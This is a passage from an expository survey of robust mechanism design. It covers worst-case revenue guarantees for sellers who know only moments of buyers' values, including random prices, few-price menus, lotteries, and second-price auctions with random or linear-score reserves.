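The seller's problem began as a choice among all possible mechanisms, and it is now a choice of $N+1$ coefficients. Since a higher constant term raises the whole hull and uses more probability, the constraint settles the constant term once the other coefficients are given. That leaves $N$ numbers. With one moment the only number is the lowest price $s$, and the seller maximises

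$$\frac{\mu-s}{\ln(\bar\theta/s)} .$$

In the running example, the guarantee is highest when the lowest price is 0.187, as before, and the maximum is fairly flat. The guarantee is 0.174 with a lowest price of 0.1 and 0.166 with a lowest price of 0.3. Both are about twice what the best fixed price guarantees, so the seller does not have to get the lowest price exactly right.

The resource constraint also explains why knowing the mean is useless without an upper limit on values. A payment that rises linearly with slope $a$ needs a total probability of $\int a/v\,dv$, which is infinite if $v$ has no limit, so the slope and the guarantee must both be zero. Knowing the variance helps because the payment can then follow a parabola, which can level off.

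### The value of moving second

The derivations above construct a saddle point and then check it. Chen and colleagues show, without constructing one, that the order of moves makes no difference for one buyer and any convex ambiguity set, even one not defined by moments.

A mechanism for one buyer comes down to a function $x(v)$, the chance that a buyer with value $v$ gets the good. It never falls as $v$ rises, and it determines the payments. For a given distribution of values, the expected revenue is linear in $x$, and for a given mechanism it is linear in the distribution. The set of possible functions $x$ is convex and compact. Under these conditions (and a mild one on continuity), a version of von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. After the swap nature moves first, the seller knows the distribution, and one fixed price is the best she can do.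 Hence

$$\max_{M}\min_{F}R(M,F)=\min_F\max_p\ p\,P(V\ge p).$$

Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a seller gains exactly as much by replacing her best fixed price with the best mechanism of any kind as she would by keeping a fixed price but learning nature's distribution before setting it. In the running example, both gains are about 0.10, the difference between 0.187 and 0.086.

The equation also helps to show when randomising doesn't help. Suppose the seller has an estimate of each buyer's value and knows that no estimate is off by more than 0.1. Whatever price she sets, the worst case is that every value is 0.1 lower than she thinks. Because the worst case doesn't depend on the price, a fixed price is optimal. Chen and colleagues give a second condition. If the worst distribution for an informed seller has a single best price, that price is also the best mechanism for an uninformed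 seller. This holds, for instance, when the seller knows that her buyers come from several groups, each with a known concave demand curve, but not how large each group is. With known moments, neither condition usually holds. The equal-revenue distribution, for example, has no single best price, because every price in its range earns the same revenue.

### Can a seller commit to a random price?

Suzdaltsev objected that buyers may not believe the seller draws the price at random. With one buyer and a posted price, the buyer may not need to believe it. If she sees a price of 0.4, she buys if the good is worth at least 0.4 to her, however she thinks the seller chose that price.

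The harder problem is whether the seller will stick to the price she draws. In the running example, 41% of the draws are at 0.5 or above, and a fixed price that high guarantees no revenue. A cautious seller who considers the worst case again after the draw will want to go back to the fixed price of 0.293. If she instead believes that nature has already chosen the equal-revenue distribution, she has no reason to switch, because every price in her range then earns 0.187 in expectation. Kos and Messner avoid the question by assuming that she can commit.

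When the buyer is still learning her value, nature's distribution represents what she chooses to find out. If she sees the price before she chooses, the seller is in the same position as with a fixed price. The seller therefore has to keep the drawn price secret until the buyer has finished her research, which a shop that displays its prices can't do.

The usual reply to these worries is that the seller can get the same result without a random price by selling chances to win the good. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who values the good at 0, ½ or 1 and a seller who knows that the mean is ½. The seller offers the good for 2/3, or a ticket for 1/3 that wins it with probability 2/3. A buyer with a value of ½ is just willing to buy the ticket. A buyer with a value of 1 is indifferent between the ticket and the good, and we assume she buys the good. The seller therefore collects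 0, 1/3 or 2/3, the same average revenue from each type of buyer as if she had charged ½ with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. Since this is always 2/3 of the buyer's value, she earns 1/3 on average under every distribution with mean ½, while the best fixed price guarantees ¼.

For the running example the menu has to be continuous. A ticket that wins with probability $x$ costs

$$a\tau\left(e^{x/a}-1\right).$$

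A 50% chance of getting the good costs 0.146 and getting it for certain costs 0.485, so the second 50% costs more than twice as much as the first. A buyer with a value of 0.5 pays 0.187 for a 59% chance. If the good is divisible and the buyer's value is proportional to the amount, $x$ can be the amount she gets instead of a probability, and nothing is random. Carrasco and colleagues (in the paper with the call-option comparison) mention this quantity pricing as one of two ways to carry out the mechanism. The other is to draw a price at random.

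The menu charges less per unit of probability for small chances than for large ones, so a buyer who can come back after losing should keep buying the smallest ticket until she wins, paying about 0.187 on average. If every buyer did this, the seller would in effect be charging a fixed price of 0.187, which guarantees only 0.072. The seller therefore has to limit each buyer to one ticket, prevent resale, and not sell to the losers later. A random price needs a similar rule, or buyers will wait for a better draw.

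Buyers in a lottery also have to trust the stated odds, and a losing ticket costs them money. The theory ignores that loss because it assumes that buyers care only about averages. With a random price, a buyer never pays more than the good is worth to her. Chen and colleagues point out that lotteries are easy to run in online games, where players already pay for a chance at a rare item, but they concede that a continuous menu may be hard to put into practice.

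### Quantities and later inspection

The straight line turns up again in two richer settings. In the first, the seller chooses how much to sell, and the buyer's benefit or the seller's cost is not proportional to the amount. Carrasco, Luz and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mechanisms*, show that if the seller knows only the mean, her profit from each buyer (payment minus cost) is still zero up to some value and linear after that. Suppose a buyer with value $v$ gets a benefit of $vq$ from an amount $q$ that costs the seller $q^2/2$. The amounts then satisfy

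$$q'(v)\,\big(v-q(v)\big)=\text{constant},$$

where $v-q$ is the net gain from a little more of the good. For the random price, the corresponding equation was $v\,h(v)=a$. With a mean of 0.5 and values up to 1, she turns away everyone with a value below 0.262 and guarantees a profit of 0.064, while a seller who knew that values were uniform would earn 0.083. Some such cutoff always exists in their model. A seller who knows the distribution may find it best to serve everyone.

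In the second setting, the seller learns after the sale what the good was worth to the buyer, as a franchising firm may if it can see the franchisee's accounts. *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) studies a rule in which the seller takes the buyer's bid as a deposit and returns part of it only if the bid proves honest. A buyer who understates the good's value forfeits the whole deposit, so the seller can charge honest buyers more without making it worthwhile to lie. For values up to 1 and a known mean $\mu$ of at least 0.315, the guarantee is $\mu/(2-\mu)$. In the running example that is 1/3, against 0.187 without inspection. Payments are again linear, at $\frac89v-\frac19$, so buyers with very low values receive a little money, though the seller can set those payments to zero without lowering the guarantee. The worst distribution puts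 3/4 of the buyers at 1/3 and the rest at 1. If values are uniform, this rule also earns 1/3. A more complicated rule with the same guarantee then earns 0.372, close to the 0.381 that a seller who knew the distribution could earn with inspection.

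## How many prices are enough

The best random price for the running example can fall anywhere between 0.187 and 1, and a seller using tickets instead would need a continuous menu of them. A long menu is hard to run and may confuse customers, so Wang (2025), in *The Power of Simple Menus in Robust Selling Mechanisms*, asked how much a seller can guarantee with only a few prices.

Suppose the seller in the running example tosses a fair coin and charges either 1/4 or 1/2. A buyer whose value is below 1/4 never buys. A buyer with a value between 1/4 and 1/2 buys only at the lower price and so pays 1/8 on average. A buyer with a value of 1/2 or more buys at either price and pays 3/8 on average. Nature has two best replies:

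- It can put two thirds of the buyers just under 1/4 and the rest at 1. Only the buyers at 1 ever pay, so revenue is $\frac13\times\frac38=\frac18$.
- It can put nearly everyone just under 1/2, with a few buyers at 1 to keep the mean right. Nearly everyone then pays 1/8 on average.

No distribution lowers revenue further, because a buyer with value $v$ pays at least $\frac12(v-\frac14)$ on average over the coin toss, and this bound averages 1/8 under every distribution with the known mean. The coin toss therefore guarantees 0.125, compared with 0.086 for the best fixed price and 0.187 for the best random price.

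A price of 1/2 alone guarantees nothing, and a price of 1/4 alone guarantees 0.083. Tossing a coin between them guarantees more than either because nature has to choose one distribution against both prices. The seller can achieve the same thing without randomizing the price by letting the buyer choose between paying 3/8 for the good and paying 1/8 for a half chance of getting it.

### The best menu of each size

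With $N$ prices $p_1<\dots<p_N$, the average payment is a step function of the buyer's value that rises at each price. Nature never needs to choose a value in the middle of a step. Raising that value to just below the next price raises the mean without raising the payment, and nature can then lower some other buyer's value to restore the mean. So only $N+1$ values matter: one just below each price, and the highest possible value $\bar\theta$. For given prices, finding the best probabilities is therefore a finite linear program, which is how Wang approaches the problem.

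At the best prices, a straight line touches the staircase at all $N+1$ of these values. Call its slope $a$, let $w_i$ be the probability of price $p_i$, and write $p_{N+1}$ for $\bar\theta$. The step at $p_i$ has height $w_ip_i$, and the line has to rise by the same amount before the next step, so $w_ip_i=a(p_{i+1}-p_i)$. With $r_i=p_{i+1}/p_i$ this becomes $w_i=a(r_i-1)$. The probabilities add up to 1, which gives $a$, and the guarantee is

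$$a(\mu-p_1)=\frac{\mu-p_1}{\sum_{i=1}^N(r_i-1)} .$$

For a given lowest price, the ratios $r_i$ always multiply to $\bar\theta/p_1$, and their sum is smallest when they are all equal. Each price should therefore exceed the one before by the same factor, and all the prices should be equally likely. Wang's condition for the lowest price is

$$\frac{\mu}{p_1}+N\Big(\frac{p_1}{\bar\theta}\Big)^{1/N}=N+1 .$$

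For the running example, the best menus are:

| Number of prices | Prices | Guarantee | Share of the fully random guarantee | Revenue if values are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 46% | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.250, 0.500 | 0.125 | 67% | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.232, 0.377, 0.614 | 0.142 | 76% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.222, 0.323, 0.471, 0.686 | 0.152 | 81% | 0.214 |
| 8 | from 0.205 to 0.820 | 0.168 | 90% | 0.207 |
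| No limit | from 0.187 to 1 | 0.187 | 100% | 0.197 |

In the uniform market, a menu of two prices earns more than a menu of any other size, partly because one of the two happens to be the best price for that market. Wang found something similar in simulations with menus chosen by competitive ratio instead. Two prices did well when buyers' values had a single peak away from zero, and a continuous range of prices did better when values clustered near zero and near the maximum.

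The formula also shows how much the choice of prices matters. In Kos and Messner's example with a mean of 3/4, a coin toss between 1/3 and 1/2 guarantees 0.260, only slightly more than the 0.25 of the best fixed price. The best pair of prices, 0.454 and 0.674, guarantees 0.306.

Wang suggests that an online shop could use two prices by setting a high regular price and running occasional promotions. This works if customers buy when they happen to visit. Customers who wait for the promotion reduce the two prices to one, much as repeat buyers did with the lottery tickets.

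### When the seller knows the variance

Wang's shortcut assumes that nature can raise values up to the next price. This assumption holds when the seller knows only the mean and the highest value, but raising values can violate a limit on the variance. For a known mean and variance, Wang therefore gave only a good two-price menu, again for the competitive ratio. In 2026 van Eck and colleagues found, for every number of prices, the menu with the highest guaranteed revenue.

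The problem is hard because nature has to choose a value $z$ for its top group of buyers. If the highest possible value were known, nature would always put them there. A higher $z$ lets nature match the known mean with fewer buyers in the group, but high values use up the allowed variance quickly. Nature's best $z$ changes whenever the seller changes any price.

For given prices, nature again makes every price earn the same revenue $R$, so the share of buyers willing to pay $p_i$ is $R/p_i$. With $z$ in place of $p_{N+1}$, the two known moments require

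$$R\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{p_{i+1}-p_i}{p_i}=\mu-p_1,\qquad R\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{p_{i+1}^2-p_i^2}{p_i}=\mu^2+\sigma^2-p_1^2 .$$

These equations determine $R$ and $z$, but they give no convenient formula for $z$ with which to find the best prices. Van Eck and colleagues get around this with two bounds. For the first, they combine the equations into a single expression for $R$ and let the seller choose $z$ along with her prices. This extra freedom can only help her, so the maximum is an upper bound on the true guarantee. They show that a maximum exists and that only one choice of prices and $z$ satisfies the conditions for it.

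For the lower bound, they build a menu from that choice. They set the probabilities so that a parabola with its peak at $z$ touches the staircase just before each step and again at $z$. The parabola lies below the staircase everywhere, so it is a dual certificate, and its average equals the upper bound. The menu therefore guarantees as much as any menu of that size can.

To calculate the menu, one needs only its two lowest prices. They give $z=\frac12\big(p_1+(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/p_1\big)$, and each later price follows from the two before it:

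$$p_i=z-\sqrt{(z-p_{i-1})\Big(z+p_{i-1}-\frac{2p_{i-1}^2}{p_{i-2}}\Big)} .$$

Two equations determine $p_1$ and $p_2$. The first requires the formula to give exactly $z$ one step after the last price, and the second requires the two moment equations to give the same $R$. The system has two equations in two unknowns however many prices the menu has.

When buyers' values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best fixed price guarantees expected revenue of 0.25 and the best random price guarantees 0.41. A seller limited to two prices should charge 0.467 with probability 54% and 0.734 otherwise, which guarantees 0.311. The worst-case distribution for this seller puts about 33% of buyers just under 0.467, 24% just under 0.734 and 42% at 1.571.

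Van Eck and colleagues first solved only the two-price case, with a long proof that they couldn't extend. Around June 2026 the AI model Claude Opus produced a complete proof for every menu size. The researchers found it so badly explained that it took them considerable time to understand and longer to rewrite, and the published proof is substantially different.

### Trading the MAD for a highest value

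A seller who knows the MAD instead of the variance can use the existing theory for a known mean and upper bound. Van Eck and colleagues prove that, for any menu of prices, the worst case over distributions with mean $\mu$ and MAD $d$ is the same as the worst case over distributions with mean $\mu-d/2$ and no value above $\mu$.

They prove it with dual certificates, but there is also a direct argument. Take any distribution with mean $\mu$ and MAD $d$, and cut every value above $\mu$ down to $\mu$. Revenue can't rise. The average amount cut is $d/2$, because deviations above and below the mean cancel, so the new mean is $\mu-d/2$. Conversely, start from a distribution with this lower mean and no value above $\mu$. Give a tiny share of the buyers enormous values, so that the mean returns to $\mu$. After a small adjustment the MAD is $d$, and revenue has hardly changed, because those buyers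 are few and never pay more than the highest price on the menu.

The substitution turns Wang's menu into the best menu for a known MAD. With one price, it turns Kos and Messner's formula $\bar\theta-\sqrt{\bar\theta(\bar\theta-\mu)}$ into $\mu-\sqrt{\mu d/2}$, the price that Roos and colleagues derived separately. A seller in the running example who knows that the MAD is 1/4 should act as if values had a mean of 3/8 and a maximum of 1/2. Her best two prices, 0.227 and 0.337, guarantee revenue of 0.153, compared with 0.125 for her best fixed price.

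The equivalence holds for any payoff that never falls as the value rises and that eventually levels off. Van Eck and colleagues point out that the newsvendor's sales are such a payoff, since they can't exceed her order.

### What each extra price adds

How many prices a seller needs depends on how spread out the values are. Van Eck and colleagues calculated the share of the fully random guarantee that the best menu secures when the seller knows the variance and the mean is 1:

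| Standard deviation | 1 price | 2 prices | 4 prices | 8 prices | Prices needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 89% | 94% | 97% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 76% | 86% | 93% | 13 |
| 1 | 38% | 59% | 76% | 87% | 24 |
| 2 | 18% | 40% | 62% | 78% | 39 |
| 4 | 6% | 25% | 49% | 70% | 57 |

The second price always adds the most. When the standard deviation is 0.5, it closes more than a third of the gap, and a seller might reasonably stop at two prices or four. When the standard deviation is 4, even eight prices fall 30% short of the guarantee.

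With a large menu, doubling the number of prices roughly halves the remaining gap. The reason is easiest to see with a known highest value. With equal ratios, the sum in the guarantee is $N\big((\bar\theta/p_1)^{1/N}-1\big)$. A fully random price has $\ln(\bar\theta/p_1)$ in its place, and the sum exceeds this by about $\ln^2(\bar\theta/p_1)/2N$. The seller therefore loses a share of about $\kappa/N$ of the fully random guarantee $\pi$, where

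$$\kappa=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\bar\theta}{\pi} .$$

In the running example $\kappa$ is 0.84. To lose no more than 5%, she needs about $0.84/0.05 \approx 17$ prices, which is also the exact number. By the equivalence, the same formula holds for a known MAD with $\mu$ in place of $\bar\theta$. For a known variance the gap also shrinks like $\kappa/N$, but the formula for $\kappa$ is longer.

Van Eck and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ rises with the variance and with the MAD. When values are more spread out, the same number of prices must cover a wider range. This leaves larger gaps between prices, and the worst-case distribution puts buyers at the top of each gap.

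### An average price that falls and then rises

Without a known highest value, the best fixed price falls as the variance grows. With two or more prices, the lowest price on the menu still falls in the examples below, but the average price eventually rises. These are the best menus for a mean of 1 and a known variance:

| Standard deviation | Best fixed price | Best two prices | Average of the two, by probability | Guarantee with two prices |
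|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.660 | 0.640, 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.467, 0.734 | 0.591 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.404 | 0.359, 0.825 | 0.580 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.298, 1.205 | 0.738 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.271, 2.135 | 1.188 | 0.035 |

In the last row, the seller charges more than twice the mean about half the time. A price of 2.135 alone would guarantee nothing, since nature could put nearly all the buyers close to 1. But because the seller also charges 0.271, nearly all of those buyers would buy at that price, and she would earn about 0.138, four times her guarantee. To reduce the revenue from the low price, nature has to push most buyers below 0.271, and a few buyers with very high values must then make up the mean. The variance limits how high those values can be, and therefore how few such buyers there can be. In the worst case, 1.7% of the buyers have a value of about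 31, and the seller uses the high price to earn more from them.

Van Eck and colleagues prove that for every menu of two or more prices, as the standard deviation grows, the average price falls at first and rises once the standard deviation is large enough. In all their calculations the average price changes direction only once, but they have not proved this. The guarantee falls throughout, so the higher average price does not mean that the seller is better off.

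If the seller knows the MAD instead, every price on the menu falls as the MAD grows, however many prices there are. With a mean of 1, the best two prices are 0.454 and 0.674 for a MAD of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 for a MAD of 1, and 0.107 and 0.326 for a MAD of 1.5. For a fixed MAD, buyers above the mean can be arbitrarily rare if their values are high enough, so no price above the mean is worth charging. Fixing the variance rules out such extreme tails. With a single price, the seller would hardly notice that assumption, because the best price falls as either measure grows.

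## Auctions when bidders' values may be correlated

A seller with one buyer has only her price to work with. With several bidders she can also make them compete, since in a second-price auction the losing bids help to set the price. How much this protects her depends on whether the bidders' values are related. In Che's model, the seller knows each bidder's mean and the highest possible value, and nature chooses the whole joint distribution. It can make sure that whenever one bidder is keen, the others are not. (Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen study a weaker adversary, who must keep the bidders independent.)

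When nature can correlate the bidders' values, its problem is still a linear program, as it was with one buyer, except that the unknowns are now the probabilities of pairs of values, or of longer lists when there are more than two bidders. If the values had to be independent, the probability of each pair would be a product of two unknowns, making the problem nonlinear.

With one known mean per bidder, the dual certificate changes only a little, becoming a plane $c_1v_1+c_2v_2+b$ over the square of possible values. If the plane is never higher than the payment to the seller, expected revenue is at least the plane's average, $c_1m_1+c_2m_2+b$.

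### Two bidders with a mean of 1/2

An earlier example showed that a second-price auction without a reserve guarantees no revenue here, since one bidder may have a value of 1 and the other 0. But if the seller can set a reserve, a reserve of 1 would earn her 1 every time against that pair. To hold her revenue down, nature has to keep the lower value low without making the higher one predictable.

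In Che's worst distribution, a fair coin picks the high bidder, and the other bidder's value is exactly $\alpha$. The high bidder's value follows the equal-revenue distribution on the range from $\alpha$ to 1. A reserve of $\alpha$ or less then earns $\alpha$, the lower value. A reserve $p$ above $\alpha$ earns $p$ with probability $\alpha/p$, so its expected revenue is also $\alpha$. The seller is therefore indifferent between all reserves.

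The mean determines $\alpha$. A bidder has value $\alpha$ half the time, and otherwise her value averages $\alpha(1-\ln\alpha)$, as in the one-buyer problem. Hence

$$\tfrac12\alpha+\tfrac12\alpha(1-\ln\alpha)=\alpha\left(1-\tfrac12\ln\alpha\right)=\tfrac12,$$

and $\alpha$ is about 0.318.

On the seller's side, let $G(r)$ be the probability that the reserve is at most $r$, and let $g(r)$ be its density above $\alpha$. If the higher value is $v_1$ and the lower is $v_2$, she collects on average

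$$\phi(v_1,v_2)=v_2\,G(v_2)+\int_{v_2}^{v_1}r\,g(r)\,dr .$$

The first term covers reserves below both values, when the winner pays $v_2$. The second covers reserves between the two values, when she pays the reserve.

The certificate has to touch $\phi$ at every pair that nature uses, which means every pair $(v,\alpha)$ with $v$ above $\alpha$. Along these pairs $\phi$ rises at the rate $v\,g(v)$, and a plane has a constant slope $c$, so $g(v)=c/v$. If the lower value moves away from $\alpha$ instead, $\phi$ changes at the rate $G(\alpha)$. The plane has the same slope in both directions because the bidders are alike, so $c=G(\alpha)$. Che puts all of this probability on a reserve of zero. The probabilities must add up to 1, so $c+c\ln(1/\alpha)=1$ and

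$$c=\frac{1}{1-\ln\alpha}\approx0.466 .$$

The seller therefore sets no reserve 47% of the time. Otherwise she draws one between 0.318 and 1 with density $0.466/r$.

It remains to check that the plane $c(v_1+v_2-\alpha)$ is never above $\phi$. There are three cases:

- If both values are above $\alpha$, then $\phi$ exceeds the plane by $c\alpha(x\ln x-x+1)$ with $x=v_2/\alpha$. The bracket is zero at $x=1$ and increases from there.
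- If $v_1$ is at least $\alpha$ and $v_2$ is at most $\alpha$, the two are equal.
- If both values are below $\alpha$, a sale happens only when the reserve is zero. Then $\phi=cv_2$, and the plane is lower because $v_1-\alpha$ is negative.

The plane's average is $c(1-\alpha)$, which equals $\alpha$. The auction therefore guarantees 0.318, compared with 0.187 for the best random price with one buyer.

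The second case shows that nature has many best replies to this auction, including the one in which one bidder has a value of 1 and the other 0. But the seller would then want to switch to a reserve of 1, so the auction and that reply don't form a saddle point.

If the two values are in fact independent and uniform, the auction earns 0.342, slightly more than the 0.333 from an auction without a reserve but well below the 0.417 from Myerson's auction with a fixed reserve of 0.5.

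### More bidders

With $n$ bidders who all have mean $m$, nature picks one of them at random to be the high bidder and holds the other $n-1$ at $\alpha$. Each bidder is then the high one with probability $1/n$, so

$$m=\alpha\left(1-\tfrac1n\ln\alpha\right).$$

When $n=1$, this reduces to the equation for the lowest random price. The seller sets no reserve with probability $(n-1)/(n-1-\ln\alpha)$ and otherwise draws a reserve with density proportional to $1/r$, as before. The certificate becomes $(\sum v_i-\alpha)/(n-1-\ln\alpha)$.

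In the running example, the guarantee rises to 0.377 with three bidders and 0.464 with ten. The probability of a positive reserve falls from 53% with two bidders to 8% with ten, and Che proves that it tends to zero as the number of bidders grows. Competition replaces the reserve because nature can no longer hold the losers' values far below their mean. With ten bidders, nine lose, and one high value can't offset nine such low ones.

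The guarantee never exceeds $m$, however many bidders there are, because every bidder's value could be exactly $m$, and then nobody would pay more. A seller who knew that the values were uniform and independent would earn close to 1 with many bidders, so the worst case here is very pessimistic.

Che points out that sellers in timber auctions, on eBay and in real-estate auctions set lower reserves than standard theory recommends given researchers' estimates of bidders' values. The vanishing reserve fits that pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for the model because sellers may have other reasons for low reserves, such as attracting more bidders.

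### Bidders with different means

When bidders' means differ, Nature makes those with higher means the high bidder more often. Suppose three bidders have means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Nature picks the first as high bidder 64% of the time and the second 36%, and gives the other of these two a value of $\alpha=0.366$. It can't include the third bidder because her mean is below $\alpha$, so it always gives her a value of 0.1, and she never affects the price.

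To find out which bidders matter, the seller adds them one at a time, starting with the highest mean. At each step she calculates $\alpha$ from the average mean of the bidders added so far, and she stops when the next bidder's mean is no higher than $\alpha$. The remaining bidders may still bid, since extra bids never lower her revenue.

The best reserve is the same for every bidder, even when their means differ. Nature matches the different means by varying each bidder's probability of being the high bidder. Whoever the high bidder is, her value has the same distribution and the second-highest value is $\alpha$, so the seller has no reason to set different reserves.

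### Could a different mechanism do better?

Che proves that this auction has the highest guarantee among what he calls competitive mechanisms. These satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility and participation constraints and never give the object to a "non-competitive" bidder, meaning one who has her lowest possible value and is certain to face a rival with a higher one. All the standard auctions qualify if they have no reserve or the same reserve for every bidder. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, may not qualify if it has a high reserve for the strong bidder and none for the weak one, because the weak bidder can then win only because the reserve excludes her rival.

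In this model nature also chooses what the bidders know about each other's values. That makes no difference in a second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, but it can matter in other auction formats. Che finds a case in which a first-price auction earns strictly less.

The restriction to competitive mechanisms is needed. Against nature's distribution above, only two kinds of sale bring in revenue on balance: a sale to a bidder with value 1, and a sale to the low bidder at $\alpha$. A competitive mechanism can't make the second kind, but Che's counterexample does. It sells to the low bidder unless the high bidder's value is 1, and earns $\alpha+\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or about 0.535. A simpler scheme, which offers the object to the first bidder for 1 and, if she refuses, to the second for $\alpha$, earns 0.426, also more than 0.318.

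Neither scheme has a good guarantee. For instance, Che's counterexample doesn't sell the object if both bidders value it at 0.5. So 0.318 may still be the best guarantee of any mechanism, but nature's distribution can't be used to prove it.

Suppose instead that nature draws both values independently from the equal-revenue distribution with mean 1/2, whose lowest value is 0.187. Virtual values are then zero except at the highest value, 1. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that against this distribution no mechanism earns more than the probability that at least one bidder has a value of 1, which is $1-(1-0.187)^2$, or about 0.339. The random-reserve auction therefore guarantees at least 94% of what any mechanism could guarantee.

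### Deterministic auctions and the convex closure

Suzdaltsev starts from the same information but allows only deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms in which no bidder ever regrets taking part. This class is still large. For example, the seller could hold an auction between two bidders and, if nobody wins, offer a third a price based on their bids. Every mechanism in the class can be described by a threshold for each bidder, calculated from the other bids. A bidder whose value is above her threshold wins and pays the threshold.

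The payment to the seller under such a mechanism can be drawn as a surface above the square of possible values. For any distribution with means $(m_1,m_2)$, the expected payment is the height of a weighted average of points on the surface, and this average lies directly above $(m_1,m_2)$. The lowest such average lies on the surface's convex closure, which is the highest convex function that never rises above the surface. The mechanism's guarantee is therefore the height of the convex closure at $(m_1,m_2)$.

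With one buyer and a fixed price $p$, the payment is 0 for values up to $p$ and $p$ for values above it. Its convex closure is 0 up to $p$ and then rises linearly to $p$ at a value of 1. At a mean of 1/2, the closure equals $p(\frac12-p)/(1-p)$, the guarantee found earlier for a fixed price.

Suzdaltsev also gives a direct argument for the revenue guarantee of the plain second-price auction with two bidders and $m_1+m_2\ge1$. For any distribution of values, nature can raise the winner's value to 1 without changing the revenue, because the winner pays the other bid. This raises the means, and nature can restore them by lowering the losers' values, which cuts the revenue. So expected revenue is lowest when the higher value is always 1. The revenue is then the lower value, $v_1+v_2-1$, which averages $m_1+m_2-1$. With means of 0.75 and 0.91, for instance, the auction guarantees 0.66.

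### Ranking bidders by linear scores

The plain auction is not the best choice when the means differ. Suzdaltsev's main theorem states that some linear-score auction has the highest guarantee in the class. Give each bidder a number $r_i$ and the score

$$s_i=\frac{v_i-r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

The bidder with the highest score wins, as long as it isn't negative, and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Each $r_i$ works like a personal reserve price, and every bidder with a value of 1 has a score of 1. If all the $r_i$ are the same, this is the usual second-price auction with a reserve.

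For the means 0.75 and 0.91, one best choice is $r_1=0$ and $r_2=0.4$. The strong bidder then wins only if her value is above $0.4+0.6v_1$, and this is also what she pays. If she values the object at 0.65 and the weak bidder values it at 0.5, the weak bidder wins and pays about 0.42. The plane

$$0.6\,v_1+\tfrac53v_2-\tfrac{19}{15}$$

never exceeds the payment. The two are equal whenever one bidder's value is 1 and the other's is at least her own $r_i$. Nature can match both means using only such pairs, so the plane is a dual certificate. Its average is 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the plain auction. Che's random reserve would guarantee 0.708 for the same two bidders while treating them alike.

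The proof of the theorem starts from an arbitrary mechanism and improves it until it is a linear-score auction:

1. Take the plane that certifies the mechanism's guarantee. If the plane slopes down in some bidder's value, remove that bidder, which doesn't lower the guarantee.
2. Replace each bidder's threshold function with the highest plane that has the same slopes and lies below it, cut off at zero. The guarantee doesn't fall, because the certificate depends only on how close the thresholds come to such a plane. But the thresholds may now be so low that two bidders both win the object, which is impossible.
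3. Look for a list of values at which every bidder's value equals her threshold. The new thresholds turn any list of values between 0 and 1 into another such list, and they do it continuously, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some list is left unchanged.
4. Use that list as the numbers $r_i$. The resulting linear-score auction sells to at most one bidder, and its thresholds are nowhere lower than those in step 2.

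The main difficulty is choosing the fixed point, because some fixed points would leave the object unsold too often. The proof does not require finding the worst-case distribution.

What remains is to choose the best $r_i$. If the means are low, meaning that $\sum\sqrt{1-m_i}$ is greater than $n-1$, the best choice is

$$r_i=1-\sqrt{1-m_i}.$$

This reserve is the price that Kos and Messner's seller would charge each bidder if there were no others, and the guarantee is the sum of the one-buyer guarantees. In the running example with two bidders, the reserve is 0.293 and the guarantee is 0.172, twice 0.086. In the worst case, both values are just under 0.293 with probability 41%, and otherwise one of them is 1 and the other is 0.293. Competition then never raises the price above the reserve, so the second bidder only adds another chance to sell.

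When reserves are low and means are high, nature gives the winner a value of 1 and keeps the loser's value low, without trying to prevent a sale. With two bidders and very high reserves ($r_1+r_2>1$), nature makes the values rise and fall together, so the seller in effect faces one bidder.

### How this compares with Myerson's auction

Myerson's auction also favours weak bidders when the values come from different distributions. A strong bidder who faces a weak rival would often win at a low price, and a handicap makes her pay more. The boundary between the values at which one bidder wins and those at which the other wins depends on the details of both distributions, whereas in Suzdaltsev's auction it is a straight line because the seller knows too little about the distributions to justify a curve.

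Suzdaltsev's reserve, unlike Myerson's, depends on the number of bidders even when they are all alike. In the running example it is 0.293 for up to three bidders. With $n \ge 4$ bidders, every reserve from 0 to $1/n$ is optimal, so the seller can do without one. A reserve above $1/n$ is then never optimal, even if every mean is close to 1, whereas Myerson's reserve can be close to 1 when values are concentrated there.

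Linear-score auctions can also leave out weak bidders, though they always keep at least two. If a third bidder with a mean of 0.36 or less joins the two with means of 0.75 and 0.91, the seller can ignore her without lowering the guarantee.

The seller needs to know only a lower limit for each mean. Under some mechanisms, a higher mean can reduce the seller's worst-case revenue. For example, a seller might sell only to the second bidder and raise that bidder's price when the first bidder reports a high value. If the first bidder's mean rises, the worst-case distribution can more often pair a high price with a value just below it, so the second bidder doesn't buy. Suzdaltsev proves that a higher mean never reduces worst-case revenue under an optimal mechanism. This helps when the seller estimates the means from past auctions, where bidders may have bid low to get better terms later.

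### When the reserve is public or the marginals are known

In *Distributionally Robust Mechanism Design*, Koçyiğit, Iyengar, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) let nature see the reserve before it chooses the distribution. Drawing the reserve at random then doesn't help the seller, who can use a fixed one instead. They found the best fixed reserve for bidders with equal means. Suzdaltsev credits them with this result and added that no other deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism does better. Koçyiğit et al. also studied lotteries that only the highest bidder can win. According to Che, the best of these has the same outcome as his auction under the distribution nature chooses.

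The seller gains from a random reserve only if it stays secret until the bids are in, and she must set it before she sees them. If she could choose it afterwards, she would set it just below the highest bid, and bidders would no longer do best by bidding their true values.

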